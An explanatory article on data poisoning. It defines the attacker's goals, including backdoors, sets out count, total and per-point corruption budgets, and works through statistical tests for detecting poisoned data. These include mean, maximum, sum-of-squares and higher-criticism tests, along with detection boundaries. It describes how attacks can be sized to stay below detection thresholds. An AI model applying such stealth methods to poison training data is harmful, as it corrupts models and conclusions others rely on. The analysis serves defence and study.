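# Sparsity and Norm Budgets in Data Poisoning

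## Data poisoning and the ways a learner can notice it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a model or carry out a statistical analysis. The attacker alters the records before training, which distorts the resulting model or published estimate. An evasion attack instead alters the inputs to a model already in use, while model poisoning alters the model's parameters directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Spam filters were another early target, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, medical and financial tables, and language models.

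Researchers usually give the attacker a budget, which limits how many records may change, how much they may change in total, or how far any one of them may move. They do this partly because attackers can't reach all the data and partly because a learner might notice the changes. These two reasons are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires some understanding of what a learner can notice.

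### Records, learner and attacker

A training set consists of n records, each of which might be a labelled photograph, an e-mail, a patient's row in a table or a single instrument reading. The learner is whoever trains a model on these records or draws a conclusion from them, perhaps after checking them. The clean data are the records before any corruption.

An attacker can change, add, delete or repeat records. NIST's definition of data poisoning mentions only inserting and modifying. Deleting and repeating records require no forgery, and *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker limited to these two actions. It represents an attack as a list of n whole numbers, one per record, where 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger number k keeps k copies of it. Every remaining record is a true observation,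 which makes the attack hard to detect by looking for fake records.

In classification, a record has two parts, an input (say, a photograph) and a label ("stop sign"). Some attackers flip labels and leave the inputs alone, while others alter only the inputs. In their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe the second kind, called "clean-label" attacks, as altering the inputs so slightly that the original labels still fit. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the data and the model in full. A black-box attacker usually trains a substitute model, designs the poison against that, and relies on it also working against the real model. Cinà and colleagues concede that full knowledge is often unrealistic, but assuming it gives the learner a worst case to plan for.

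The poisoned fraction is the number of corrupted points divided by the size of the training set. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as small, but in a data set of hundreds of millions of records scraped from the web, 10% would be tens of millions of records.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest goal is to make a model perform worse on inputs of every kind. Security researchers call this an availability attack because a bad enough model is unusable. In an early case that NIST describes, the attacker supplied e-mails that were labeled as spam in the training set but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then flagged more legitimate mail as spam.

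In targeted poisoning, a second kind of attacker wants to cause one or a few wrong predictions without changing the others. For example, the attacker may want a particular file to pass as harmless or a particular face to get the wrong name.

The third goal is a backdoor, learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The best-known early example is BadNets, from 2017, in which image classifiers behaved normally until a small visual mark appeared in the picture. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) calls it a landmark. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two goals because somebody has to put the trigger into an input once the model is in use. NIST points out that no other attack in the literature needs control of both the training data and the test data.

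Some sources use fewer than three categories. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates availability attacks from "integrity" attacks, which include backdoors. Three categories are more useful here because the three goals leave different traces in the trained model.

An attacker's goals are somewhat different when the learner produces a conclusion. A Bayesian analyst produces a posterior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity given the data. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) argue in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* that an attacker usually cares about a few summaries of the posterior, such as its mean, or just the decision that follows, and rarely about the whole distribution. If a regulator approves a drug whenever its estimated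 benefit exceeds some threshold, the attacker only needs to get the estimate onto the desired side of that threshold.

### Four ways of noticing

Any check will sometimes flag clean data, and the probability that it does is its false alarm rate. An attack is stealthy if the learner's checks are unlikely to flag the poisoned data at a stated false alarm rate. The rate must be stated because a learner could catch every attack by rejecting every data set.

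The most obvious check is to inspect records one at a time. A body temperature of 400 degrees is wrong whatever the rest of the table contains, and a picture of a dog labeled "cat" is suspicious to anyone who looks at it. Outlier detection automates this by measuring how far each record lies from the others. Another method, which Nelson and colleagues devised and NIST describes, tests a record's effect by adding it to the training data and excluding it if the model's accuracy falls. Either way, the learner needs a standard of what is normal. This can come from a trusted reference, meaning data or knowledge the learner knows is uncorrupted, or from the training set itself, which the attacker has already altered.

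A data set can also be wrong when every record in it is correct. Suppose somebody removes the patients who did worst from a medical trial. Each remaining row is true, so checking rows one at a time will reveal nothing. But the average has moved, the low end of the distribution looks thin, and there are fewer rows than there were patients. The learner can therefore test the data set as a whole by comparing its average, spread, shape or size with what they ought to be. Repeated records may show up as too many exact duplicates. These tests can detect the combined effect of many changes that are too small to see individually, but they usually can't identify the records responsible.

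A third method, used by auditors, is to draw some records at random and compare each with its source, such as the paper form or the instrument's log. This can expose even a plausible forgery, because the learner checks the value against the source rather than against an expectation. A sample from the training set can't contain a deleted record, so to detect deletions the learner has to sample from the source and look for each record in the training set. The method fails if the attacker also controls the source. The closest method in NIST's taxonomy is provenance and integrity attestation, which means documenting where data came from and being able to show that nobody has altered them since. Attestation protects a data set from that moment onwards, but doesn't address poison already in it.

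Finally, the learner can check the trained model instead of the data, usually by measuring its accuracy on a validation set, a batch of examples that the learner has kept apart and believes to be clean. NIST says that this usually detects availability attacks, because they lower the standard performance measures so much. It adds that detection as late as testing or deployment may be less desirable, and that many defences aim to prevent these attacks during training. Cinà and colleagues point out that attacking accuracy makes no sense for an untrusted firm hired to do the training, because a visibly worse model would fail the customer's validation.

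Targeted poisoning and backdoors are harder to notice. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, warns that a model can pass routine evaluation and receive full certification with the manipulation still inside it. Validation examples don't contain the backdoor's trigger and are unlikely to include the one input that a targeted attack is aimed at. The learner therefore needs other checks, such as trying to reconstruct a possible trigger from the model's behaviour or screening inputs once the model is in use.

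Data poisoning is sometimes easy to notice without a statistical test. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from its conversations. Users taught it to produce offensive statements, and the company withdrew it within a day.

Some defences reduce the influence of poisoned records without needing to identify them. Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six families, one of which, robust training, does this by changing the training procedure.

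What the learner does after an alarm depends on which check raised it. If single records look wrong, the learner can drop them, which is called data sanitization. A false alarm then removes a few good records, though these may be the rare cases that the model most needed. A test of the whole set doesn't identify which records are corrupted, so the learner must either discard the set and collect another (or go back to an older copy), or decline to draw a conclusion. An audit identifies the corrupted records in the sample, but the learner has to guess at the ones outside it. If the model is already in use, the learner can withdraw it and try to trace the misbehaviour back to the records responsible, which NIST calls poison forensics.

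An attacker can sometimes succeed even when the learner declines to draw a conclusion. If a regulator throws out a drug trial, an attacker who wanted the drug approved has failed, but one who wanted it kept off the market may be satisfied. Most work on stealthy poisoning assumes the first kind of attacker, for whom detection means failure.

### Access and stealth

The first reason for a limited budget is access: the attacker can reach only some of the data. This is a fact about the world, and it is sometimes possible to measure it. A web-scale image data set is typically a list of addresses, and the images themselves sit on other people's sites. Some of those sites have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys such a name controls what later visitors download. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a buyer could have obtained more than 0.01% of each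 of ten recent data sets in this way. For LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images, $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%, which comes to about 200,000 images. (This is also a case where going back to the source doesn't help. The address now leads to the attacker's image, and only a copy or a fingerprint of the original would reveal the swap.)

The second reason is stealth, where the attacker could change more data but chooses not to. Carreau and colleagues write, "To avoid detection, the attacker cannot change many data points." They cap the total number of deletions and extra copies, and separately the number of copies of any one record. Naveiro and colleagues use the same two caps and justify them by both limited resources and the wish to avoid detection.

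A cap works the same way in the mathematics whether it reflects limited access or a need for stealth, but the two kinds of limit mean different things. An access limit holds whether or not the learner checks anything, and the learner lowers it by controlling who can write to the data. A stealth limit exists only because of the learner's checks, so it should change when they do. Without checks, an attacker has no reason for restraint. The people who corrupted Tay had plenty of access and made no attempt to hide. Stealth also didn't restrain the attackers who, according to NIST, sent millions of e-mails in the hope of corrupting Gmail's spam filter. Limited access, in turn, doesn't make an attack stealthy. An attacker who can reach only ten records out of a million can still be noticed if the values in them are absurd.

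The same restriction can come from limited access or from the need to avoid detection. An attacker may leave labels alone because experts assign them and the attacker can't change them, as when people upload files to a malware-scanning service that does its own labelling. An attacker who can change the labels may also leave them alone, expecting someone to notice a wrong one.

Carreau and colleagues' use of the stealth argument has a gap. Their learner is "oblivious", meaning that it doesn't suspect an adversary or allow for one in its model. They use a cap on the number of changes in place of a detection test, and specify neither a test nor a false alarm rate. That is a reasonable simplification for finding out how much harm a few changes can do, but it leaves open whether an attack within the cap would escape a learner that did look. The answer must depend on which of the four checks the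 learner runs.

### The running example

Suppose a learner estimates a mean by averaging 10,000 measurements. When the data are clean, each measurement is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 68% of clean measurements fall between −1 and 1, and about 27 in 10,000 lie further than 3 from zero. Even with clean data, the average varies around 0 by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

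For example, a factory might measure 10,000 parts and record each measurement as a deviation from last year's average, in units of last year's spread. The learner wants to know whether the average has moved. If nobody has tampered with last year's records, the learner can use them as a trusted reference for what clean readings look like when nothing in the factory has changed. Without them, the learner has to judge the 10,000 readings by comparing them with one another.

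The attacker wants to raise the average and alters readings in place, so there are still 10,000 of them. The learner can use versions of all four checks: look for individual readings too far from 0, compare the whole batch with the bell curve, remeasure some randomly chosen parts, or check whether the final average makes sense given what else is known about the factory. Backdoors and single wrong predictions are not possible in this example, because an average takes no inputs once computed.

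## Three measures of corruption: how many points, how much in total, how much at each

In the factory example, every corrupted reading replaces a true one, so the corruption vector describes the whole attack. It has n entries, one per reading, each equal to the reported value minus the true value. An entry of 0 means the attacker left that reading alone. The learner receives the reported values but not the vector.

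Researchers measure the size of a corruption vector in three ways, with names borrowed from the mathematics of vectors:

- L0 is the number of entries that aren't zero.
- L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values, so a change of −2 counts as 2.
- L-infinity is the largest absolute value of any entry.

An L0 limit is a count budget, an L1 limit is a total budget, and an L-infinity limit is a per-point cap. Papers often state the count budget as a fraction of the training set, although *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that poisoning the same fraction of a larger set seems to do less damage.

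Suppose there are ten readings and the corruption vector is (0, 0, 3, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0). Three entries differ from zero, so L0 is 3. L1 is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and L-infinity is 3. If the attacker doubles every change, L1 and L-infinity double to 9 and 6, but L0 stays at 3. A norm has to double when the vector does, so L0 isn't strictly a norm, though most authors call it one.

### How the three sizes are related

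If the attacker changes at most k points, each by at most c, the total can't exceed k × c. In the list of ten, k × c is 3 × 3 = 9, and the actual total of 4.5 is lower because two of the three changes are smaller than c.

To reach a total corruption of B with a cap of c per point, an attacker must change at least B/c points. With a total of 4.5 and a cap of 3, B/c is 1.5, so the attacker must change at least two points.

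The total also limits how far the mean can move, to at most B/n. The mean moves by the sum of the entries divided by n, and that sum can't be larger than the sum of their absolute values, which is B. The mean moves by exactly B/n only if all the changes go in the same direction. In the list of ten, B/n is 0.45, but the mean moves by 0.25 because the −1 offsets part of the other two changes.

With the factory's 10,000 readings, raising the mean by 0.01 therefore costs a total of at least 100. (A shift of 0.01 is as large as the standard deviation of the average's ordinary chance variation.) The attacker can spend the 100 in very different ways:

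| Changes made | L0 | L1 | L-infinity | Shift in the mean | Typical standard deviation of the readings afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 changes of 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 50 changes of 2 | 50 | 100 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 changes of 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that the attacker picks readings without regard to their values. All three attacks raise the average by the same amount, but the resulting data sets have different shapes. Ten readings near 10 sit far to the right of everything else. Fifty readings raised by 2 mostly land between 0 and 4, where there are already clean readings, and make that side of the curve slightly heavier. When every reading rises by 0.01, the whole curve shifts to the right without changing shape.

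One number can summarise how evenly an attacker has spread the changes. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) divides the L1 norm by n times the L-infinity norm, where n is the number of entries. The paper applies this ratio to a classifier's weights, but it works for any vector. It ranges from 1/n, when only one entry is nonzero, to 1, when all entries are equally large. The attacks in the table score 0.001, 0.005 and 1.

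### Why one limit isn't enough

A count budget without a cap on the size of each change doesn't limit the damage to an average. To raise the factory's mean by 5, the attacker can add 50,000 to a single reading.

Linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, can be similarly vulnerable. The usual training methods, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, penalise a misclassified record more the further it lies on the wrong side, so one record placed far enough away can outweigh the rest. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) prove in *Resilient Linear Classification* that tampering with one record can make a classifier trained this way get every clean record of a class wrong. The proof assumes the worst-case data set as well as the worst-case attack, so not every real data set is necessarily this fragile.

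Their remedy is to count errors without weighting them by distance, and to accept only classifiers that get more than half of each class right in the training data. This rule avoids total failure on a class until the attacker has tampered with half the records of one class or the other, and they show that no linear method of the kind they consider does better. Because a record's influence no longer grows with its distance, the rule in effect caps the influence of each corrupted record, which the attacker's budget did not do. The error still rises with the number of corrupted records.

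A cap without a count budget has the opposite problem. If no reading may move by more than 0.1, the attacker can still raise all 10,000 by 0.1, which raises the mean by 0.1, ten times its chance variation.

A total budget limits the damage to an average to B/n, but it doesn't limit how the attacker distributes the corruption. The attacker could put all 100 units into one reading. The average shifts by the same amount wherever the units go, so an attacker targeting it has no reason to prefer one row of the table above to another. Other statistics do depend on where the units go, and the resulting attack can be small in total but very conspicuous.

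### Budgets in machine teaching

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) gives attackers' budgets a general form, where earlier work had mostly relied on heuristics. It builds on machine teaching, the study of how to design a training set that will lead a learner to a chosen model. Machine teaching began with education in mind, where a teacher designs the best lesson for a student, and Mei and Zhu noticed that a poisoner faces the same problem.

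In this formulation, the attacker picks the training set that minimises the sum of risk and effort. Risk is how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and effort is how far the poisoned data are from the originals. The attacker has to anticipate which model the learner will produce from each possible data set, so the learner's optimisation problem (training) is nested inside the attacker's (choosing the data).

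Mei and Zhu model the attacker's abilities and caution separately. They express abilities as a hard limit, such as allowing at most B items to differ, and caution as the effort term, because an attacker who wants to evade detection prefers small changes. This is close to the distinction between access and stealth.

They then show how much the choice of effort measure matters, using records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 points slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. The attacker wants to flatten the line to hide the trend, and may change only the number of frozen days.

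The slope of a fitted line is a weighted sum of the data, in which a year's weight is proportional to its distance from the middle year. A change of one day in 2000 therefore tilts the line 50 times as much as a change of one day in 1951. An attacker who minimises L1 puts everything into one of the years with the largest weight, and in Mei and Zhu's solution only the last point moves. If effort is instead the sum of the squared changes, the cheapest attack pivots the whole data set around its middle, taking days away from early years and adding them to late ones. The approximate sizes follow from the slope of −0.1:

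| What the attacker minimises | Years changed | Total change (days) | Largest change (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total change (L1) | 1 | 172 | 172 |
| Sum of squared changes | 100 | 255 | 5 |
| Largest change (L-infinity) | 100 | 337 | 3.4 |

Mei and Zhu work out the attacks in the first two rows, and the last row applies the same formula to a case they leave out. All three attacks flatten the line completely. The attack with the smallest total adds more than five months of ice to a single year, which anyone looking at a plot would notice. Mei and Zhu conclude that analysts facing this kind of attacker should examine the extreme items.

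This is hard to reconcile with the reason for having an effort term. Mei and Zhu (2015) write in a companion report, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, that "More manipulation on the training data implies a higher risk of detection." That may be true for changes of the same kind, but it isn't true in general of the total change, since the 172-day attack has the smallest total of the three and is the easiest to see.

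Effort is more useful for comparing attacks of the same kind. In another of their experiments, the attacker alters the measured properties of 1,600 wines so that a classifier appears to judge quality by alcohol alone. Effort here is a weighted sum of squared changes. The optimised attack reaches its goal with an effort of 370, while a simpler attack needs 515. The optimised attack disturbs the data less by this measure, but we can't convert 370 into a probability that somebody notices.

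### Why L1 often stands in for L0

Many attackers face a count budget, meaning they can reach some number of records and want to choose the best ones. Finding the best set exactly is hard because there are so many combinations. Stanford University's *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems*, a set of lecture slides, notes that n entries allow 2ⁿ patterns of zero and non-zero, and that trying them all might be practical up to about n = 10 but not beyond about 15. Smarter searches can handle some larger cases, but the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

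Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, tackle the exact version anyway. They give each record a switch that is either 0 (untouched) or 1 (changed). The switches may sum to no more than the count budget, and a record can move by at most the cap times its switch, so a record whose switch is 0 can't move at all. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack on the whole training process and proves that no other attack within the budget does more damage. This requires a lot of computation, and they demonstrate exact results only for small linear models.

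The usual shortcut is to let each switch take any value between 0 and 1. A record that moves by half the cap then needs a switch of only ½. In general, each switch equals the size of its record's change divided by the cap, so the switches add up to L1/c. The relaxed problem therefore replaces the count with the total change divided by the cap, which is the same B/c as before. Since B/c is the smallest number of points that could account for the total, the relaxed count never exceeds the true one.

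The shortcut is useful because it makes the set of allowed vectors convex, meaning that the set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one non-zero entry, but their midpoint (½, ½) has two, so the set of vectors with at most one non-zero entry isn't convex. All three have an L1 norm of 1, so a total budget of 1 allows the midpoint too. If the rest of the problem is also convex, a solver that keeps making small improvements will reach the best answer instead of getting stuck at a worse one.

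L1 also tends to produce sparse solutions, with few non-zero entries. If the budget limits the sum of squared changes, moving one record by 10 uses 100 units, while moving ten records by 1 each uses only 10. Under L1 both use 10, so spreading the change has no such advantage, and the attacker does best by putting all of it where a unit has the most effect, as happened at Lake Mendota. If there is also a cap on each record, the attacker changes the most influential record up to the cap, then the next one, and so on.

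Minimising L1 gives a sparse solution, but not always the sparsest. In one example from the Stanford slides, the goal is to satisfy 100 inequalities in 50 variables with as few non-zero variables as possible. Minimising L1 leaves 44 non-zero variables. Repeating this with heavier penalties on the small entries leaves 36, and an exact search finds a solution with 32. An attack found by minimising L1 may likewise corrupt more records than it needs to, so it is poor evidence of the smallest number that would work.

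A learner can also use L1 to undo corruption. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) consider measurements that are exact linear functions of unknown quantities, except for a few that contain arbitrary errors. They prove that if few enough measurements are wrong, minimising the sum of absolute discrepancies recovers the unknowns exactly, however large the errors. When a single quantity is measured many times, this amounts to taking the median. No method can succeed in general once half the measurements are wrong, because one half could fit one answer and the other half another.

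It is less clear how few the errors must be. For random designs with twice as many measurements as unknowns, their proof covers errors in about 0.02% of the measurements, while in their simulations recovery worked with errors in up to about 17%. Exact recovery also requires the uncorrupted measurements to be free of noise, and the factory's readings are noisy.

### Labels, missing originals and records with many parts

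The definitions are simplest when each record is one number and each corrupted number replaces an original one, but much of the poisoning literature deals with other cases.

In classification, a label is either right or wrong. If each flipped label counts as a change of size 1, L0 and L1 are always equal, and a cap of 1 on the change to each label has no effect. L0 and L1 can differ if some flips count more than others. The companion report by Mei and Zhu gives each label a weight, representing either the work of flipping it or the risk that someone notices, and limits the total weight of the flipped labels. Their test on 699 breast cancer records uses random weights between 1 and 10. Setting realistic weights would require knowing which wrong labels a reader would catch, which is much harder to determine than the number of flipped labels.

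When records are deleted or repeated, the corruption vector can list how much each record's number of copies changes, as with the whole-number weights of Carreau and colleagues. A deletion then has size 1 whether the missing reading was 0.1 or 4, so capping the total at B doesn't limit the shift in the mean to B/n.

An added record has no original, so the distance it has moved is undefined. The natural alternative is to limit where the record may lie. For attackers who substitute arbitrary records, Sosnin and colleagues require each new record to fall inside a fixed region, such as the range of physically possible measurements. If the factory accepts only readings between −3 and 3, an attacker who adds 100 readings of 3 to a clean batch of 10,000 with mean 0 raises the mean to 300/10,100, or about 0.03.

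A defense that limits where poisoned records can lie must also limit how many the attacker can add. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) considers a learner that updates its model one record at a time and rejects any record whose length as a vector exceeds a bound. The paper proves that a simple attack can still bring the model as close as the attacker likes to a chosen target, using a number of records that grows only with the logarithm of the precision. A tighter bound would slow the attack, but it would also reject clean records.

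Additions also make counting ambiguous, because replacing one record with another can count as one change or as two, a removal and an addition. Mei and Zhu define their count budget by the number of items that are in one data set but not the other. Read literally, this counts a modified record twice, so a budget of 10 permits five modifications. Sosnin and colleagues count a substitution once. Budgets from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same attack.

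The most common confusion is between changes within a record and changes across records, and it arises when a record has many parts. A small greyscale image might have 784 pixels, so the attacker's change to that one image is a vector of 784 numbers with its own L0, L1 and L-infinity norms. Those norms measure the change within one record, while the count budget, total budget and per-point cap apply across records. Measuring the change to each of the n records with a chosen norm gives n numbers, which form the corruption vector.

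In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) set separate limits on how many records an attacker may alter, how much the features of each may change, and how much its label may change, with separate norms for features and labels. Papers on image poisoning also usually limit both the number of images and the change within each, but they tend to mention L-infinity only for the pixels. The standard setting in *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) is five poisoned images with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on the change within each. An "L-infinity attack" in this literature may therefore involve very few records, whereas in the factory an attacker with only a per-point cap could alter all of them.

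*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) varies the number of poisoned images and the limit on pixel changes separately, and finds that the pixel limit affects the success rate more. The attack performs decently with poison amounting to 0.2% of the training set, but only if the pixel limit is at least 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That would be about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a norm limit means little without its units. The same problem arises in a table with one column in years and another in dollars. Mei and Zhu deal with it in the wine data by rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1.

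The norm used to limit changes within a record also affects what those changes look like. Demontis and colleagues compare evasion attacks on images of handwritten digits, but the same geometry applies to poisoning. An L1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like specks of salt and pepper. An L2 limit, which uses ordinary straight-line distance, leads to small changes in many pixels, which look like a slight blur.

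They also describe a budget that combines the two levels by taking a norm within each training record and limiting the sum of these norms over all records. Earlier work had shown that, under mild conditions, training a support vector machine to withstand the worst disturbance within such a budget is equivalent to training it normally with a penalty on the size of its weights. Many learners already use such a penalty, so they have some protection against a small total budget, even if the penalty wasn't chosen to defend against poisoning.

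There is no natural measure of distance between texts. Demontis and colleagues represent e-mails by which of 200 selected terms appear, so distance can be measured by counting the words that differ. But this count doesn't reliably track changes in meaning. Inserting "not" changes one word and reverses a sentence's meaning, while replacing every word with a synonym may preserve it. The number of altered documents is still well defined, but a cap on how much each document changes depends on whether the learner's check compares spelling, vocabulary or meaning.

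## Why both a few extreme points and many small changes can be detected

The three attacks on the factory's average (10 changes of size 10, 50 of size 2 and 10,000 of size 0.01) alter the shape of the data in different ways, so a test that detects one may miss another. It helps to know how well any test could do before comparing particular tests.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

A learner who checks a data set chooses between the hypothesis that the data are clean and the hypothesis that somebody has corrupted them. The learner can raise a false alarm by flagging clean data or commit a miss by passing corrupted data. Moving a test's threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

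Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine while the controller sees only the machine's measurements. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than one that ignores the measurements and guesses, so the definition doesn't depend on which detector the controller uses.

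Few attacks are perfectly stealthy, so we need to measure how much better than guessing a test can do. Clean data vary by chance, so we can treat a clean data set as a draw from one probability distribution over possible data sets and a corrupted data set as a draw from another. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no data sets in common.

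One such event is that the learner's test flags the data. When the data are clean, its probability is the false alarm rate. When they are corrupted, its probability is one minus the miss rate. These two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance, so for every test:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test with the fewest misses at a given false alarm rate flags the data sets whose probability under corruption is highest relative to their probability when clean. If the learner flags every data set that is more probable under corruption than when clean, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

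The attack that adds 0.01 to every reading shifts the average by one standard deviation of that average, and the best test for it uses only the average. The total variation distance between clean and poisoned readings is 0.38, so the false alarm rate and the miss rate sum to at least 0.62. If the learner accepts a 5% false alarm rate, even the best test will miss this attack 74% of the time.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between whole data sets is usually easier to calculate than the total variation distance. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a corrupted data set's probability under corruption and its probability when clean. If the records are independent, their divergences add up, and shifting one standard normal reading by c contributes c²/2. The divergence of the uniform attack is therefore 10,000 × 0.01²/2 = 0.5.

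Pinsker's inequality limits detection because it bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence. Here the bound is 0.5, and the true distance is 0.38. When the divergence exceeds 2, Pinsker's bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−divergence)), is always below 1, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that it is tighter than Pinsker's when the divergence is above about 1.59.

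The divergence depends on the squares of the changes, so spreading a fixed total change over more readings reduces it. If the learner had a list of the readings the attacker might have altered, the divergence would be 500 for 10 changes of size 10 and 100 for 50 changes of size 2. The true values are lower because the learner doesn't have this list.

The divergence also grows with the number of records, so an attack that shifts every reading by a fixed amount is easier to detect in a larger data set. To stay equally well hidden as the number of readings n grows, the attacker must shrink the shift in proportion to 1/√n. The chance variation of the average shrinks at the same rate, so a hidden uniform shift never moves the average far beyond its ordinary noise. All this assumes that the learner knows the distribution of clean data.

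### Three tests on the factory's readings

Suppose the learner knows that clean readings follow the standard normal distribution and sets each test's threshold so that its false alarm rate is 5%.

The first test uses the largest reading. Among 10,000 clean readings, the largest is about 3.9 on average, and it exceeds 4.41 in 5% of clean data sets. The second test uses the mean, which has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its 5% threshold is 0.0164. The third test uses the sum of the squared readings, which averages 10,000 in clean data with a standard deviation of about 141, so its 5% threshold is about 10,233.

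The probability that each test flags the corrupted data follows from the normal distribution. As before, the attacker picks readings without regard to their values.

| Changes made | Largest reading | Mean | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 changes of 10 | over 99.9% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 changes of 2 | 36% | 26% | 41% |
| 10,000 changes of 0.01 | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| 10,000 changes of 0.04 | 6% | 99% | 6% |

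The mean test does equally well against the first three attacks because it depends only on the total change, which is 100 for each. The sum of squares rises on average by the sum of the squared changes, which is 1,000 for ten changes of 10, 200 for fifty changes of 2, and 1 for the uniform attack. Its standard deviation is 141, so the first increase is about seven standard deviations and the last is negligible.

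The last row has four times the total budget. Single readings can't reveal this attack, because a change of 0.04 is tiny next to the ordinary spread of 1. The largest reading and the sum of squares hardly help either. But all the changes point the same way, so they move the mean by four standard errors, and the mean test detects the attack 99% of the time. A tight per-point cap therefore doesn't guarantee a stealthy attack if the attacker changes every point by the full amount allowed.

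A learner who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can run all three tests. If each has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate could be as high as 15%, so each test needs a stricter threshold. Stricter thresholds hardly affect the detection of ten changes of size 10, which are far beyond any reasonable threshold, but they make weaker attacks harder to catch.

### Rare and weak changes

None of the three tests reliably detects 50 changes of 2. The altered readings are too few to move the mean much and too close to the others to stand out.

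The learner can do better than any of the three tests by counting the readings above a moderate threshold, such as 3. Clean data contain about 13.5 such readings on average, and the attack adds about 8. If the learner flags any data set with 21 or more, it catches the attack about 56% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%, lower than any of theirs.

The threshold is hard to choose without knowing the size of the changes. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, develop a solution from a passing remark by the statistician John Tukey. At each threshold, the learner counts the readings above it, subtracts the count expected in clean data, and divides by the standard deviation of the clean-data count. The test statistic, called higher criticism, is the largest of these scores over a range of thresholds. The largest of many scores is more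 likely to be high by chance, so the learner must require a higher score than it would for a single threshold chosen in advance.

To find out when such attacks are detectable at all, statisticians study what happens as n grows. In the standard model, the attacker corrupts a fraction n^(−β) of the readings and raises each by √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means fewer corrupted readings, and a larger r means bigger changes. The model uses this scale because the largest of n clean readings is roughly √(2 log n), which is the size of a change with r = 1.

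Yuri Ingster first found the boundary between attacks that the learner can detect and attacks that no test can detect. If β is between 1/2 and 1, which is known as the sparse regime, detection is possible in the limit when

- r > β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4;
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4.

Below the boundary, even the best test does no better than guessing in the limit.

Counting the readings above a threshold of √(2q log n) shows where the two formulas come from. If we ignore logarithmic factors, about n^(1−q) clean readings exceed the threshold, with chance variation of about n^((1−q)/2). When the threshold is higher than the shift, about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) corrupted readings also exceed it. The learner can detect the attack if, for some q, this corrupted count is larger than the chance variation in the clean count.

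When r is at most 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, which puts the threshold at twice the size of the shift and gives the first formula. When r is above 1/4, that threshold would lie beyond the largest clean reading, and raising the threshold past that reading only loses corrupted readings. The learner then does best with q = 1, at the edge of the clean data, which gives the second formula. A test based on the largest reading always uses q = 1, so its boundary is the second formula for every β. It is as good as any other test only when β is at least 3/4.

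If β = 0.6 in the factory, the attacker corrupts 10,000^0.4, or about 40, readings. The detection boundary is r = 0.1, which is a shift of √(2 × 0.1 × log 10,000), or about 1.36. The boundary for the largest-value test is a shift of about 1.58. If the attacker raises the 40 readings by an amount between these boundaries, such as 1.5, higher criticism can detect the attack in the limit, but the largest-value test can't. The mean test doesn't help either, because 40 changes of 1.5 move the mean by only 0.6 of a standard error.

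With about 10 corrupted readings, β is 0.75 and the two boundaries meet at a shift of about 2.15. With fewer corrupted readings, looking for extreme values works as well as any other method.

If β is below 1/2, the attacker corrupts more than √n readings, which in the factory means more than 100. In this dense regime, the learner can detect even very small shifts. A shift of n^(−s) is detectable when s < 1/2 − β. This is the condition for the mean to move by much more than its standard error, so the mean test is enough. Higher criticism is optimal here too, as *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes, so the learner can use it without knowing which regime the attacker has chosen.

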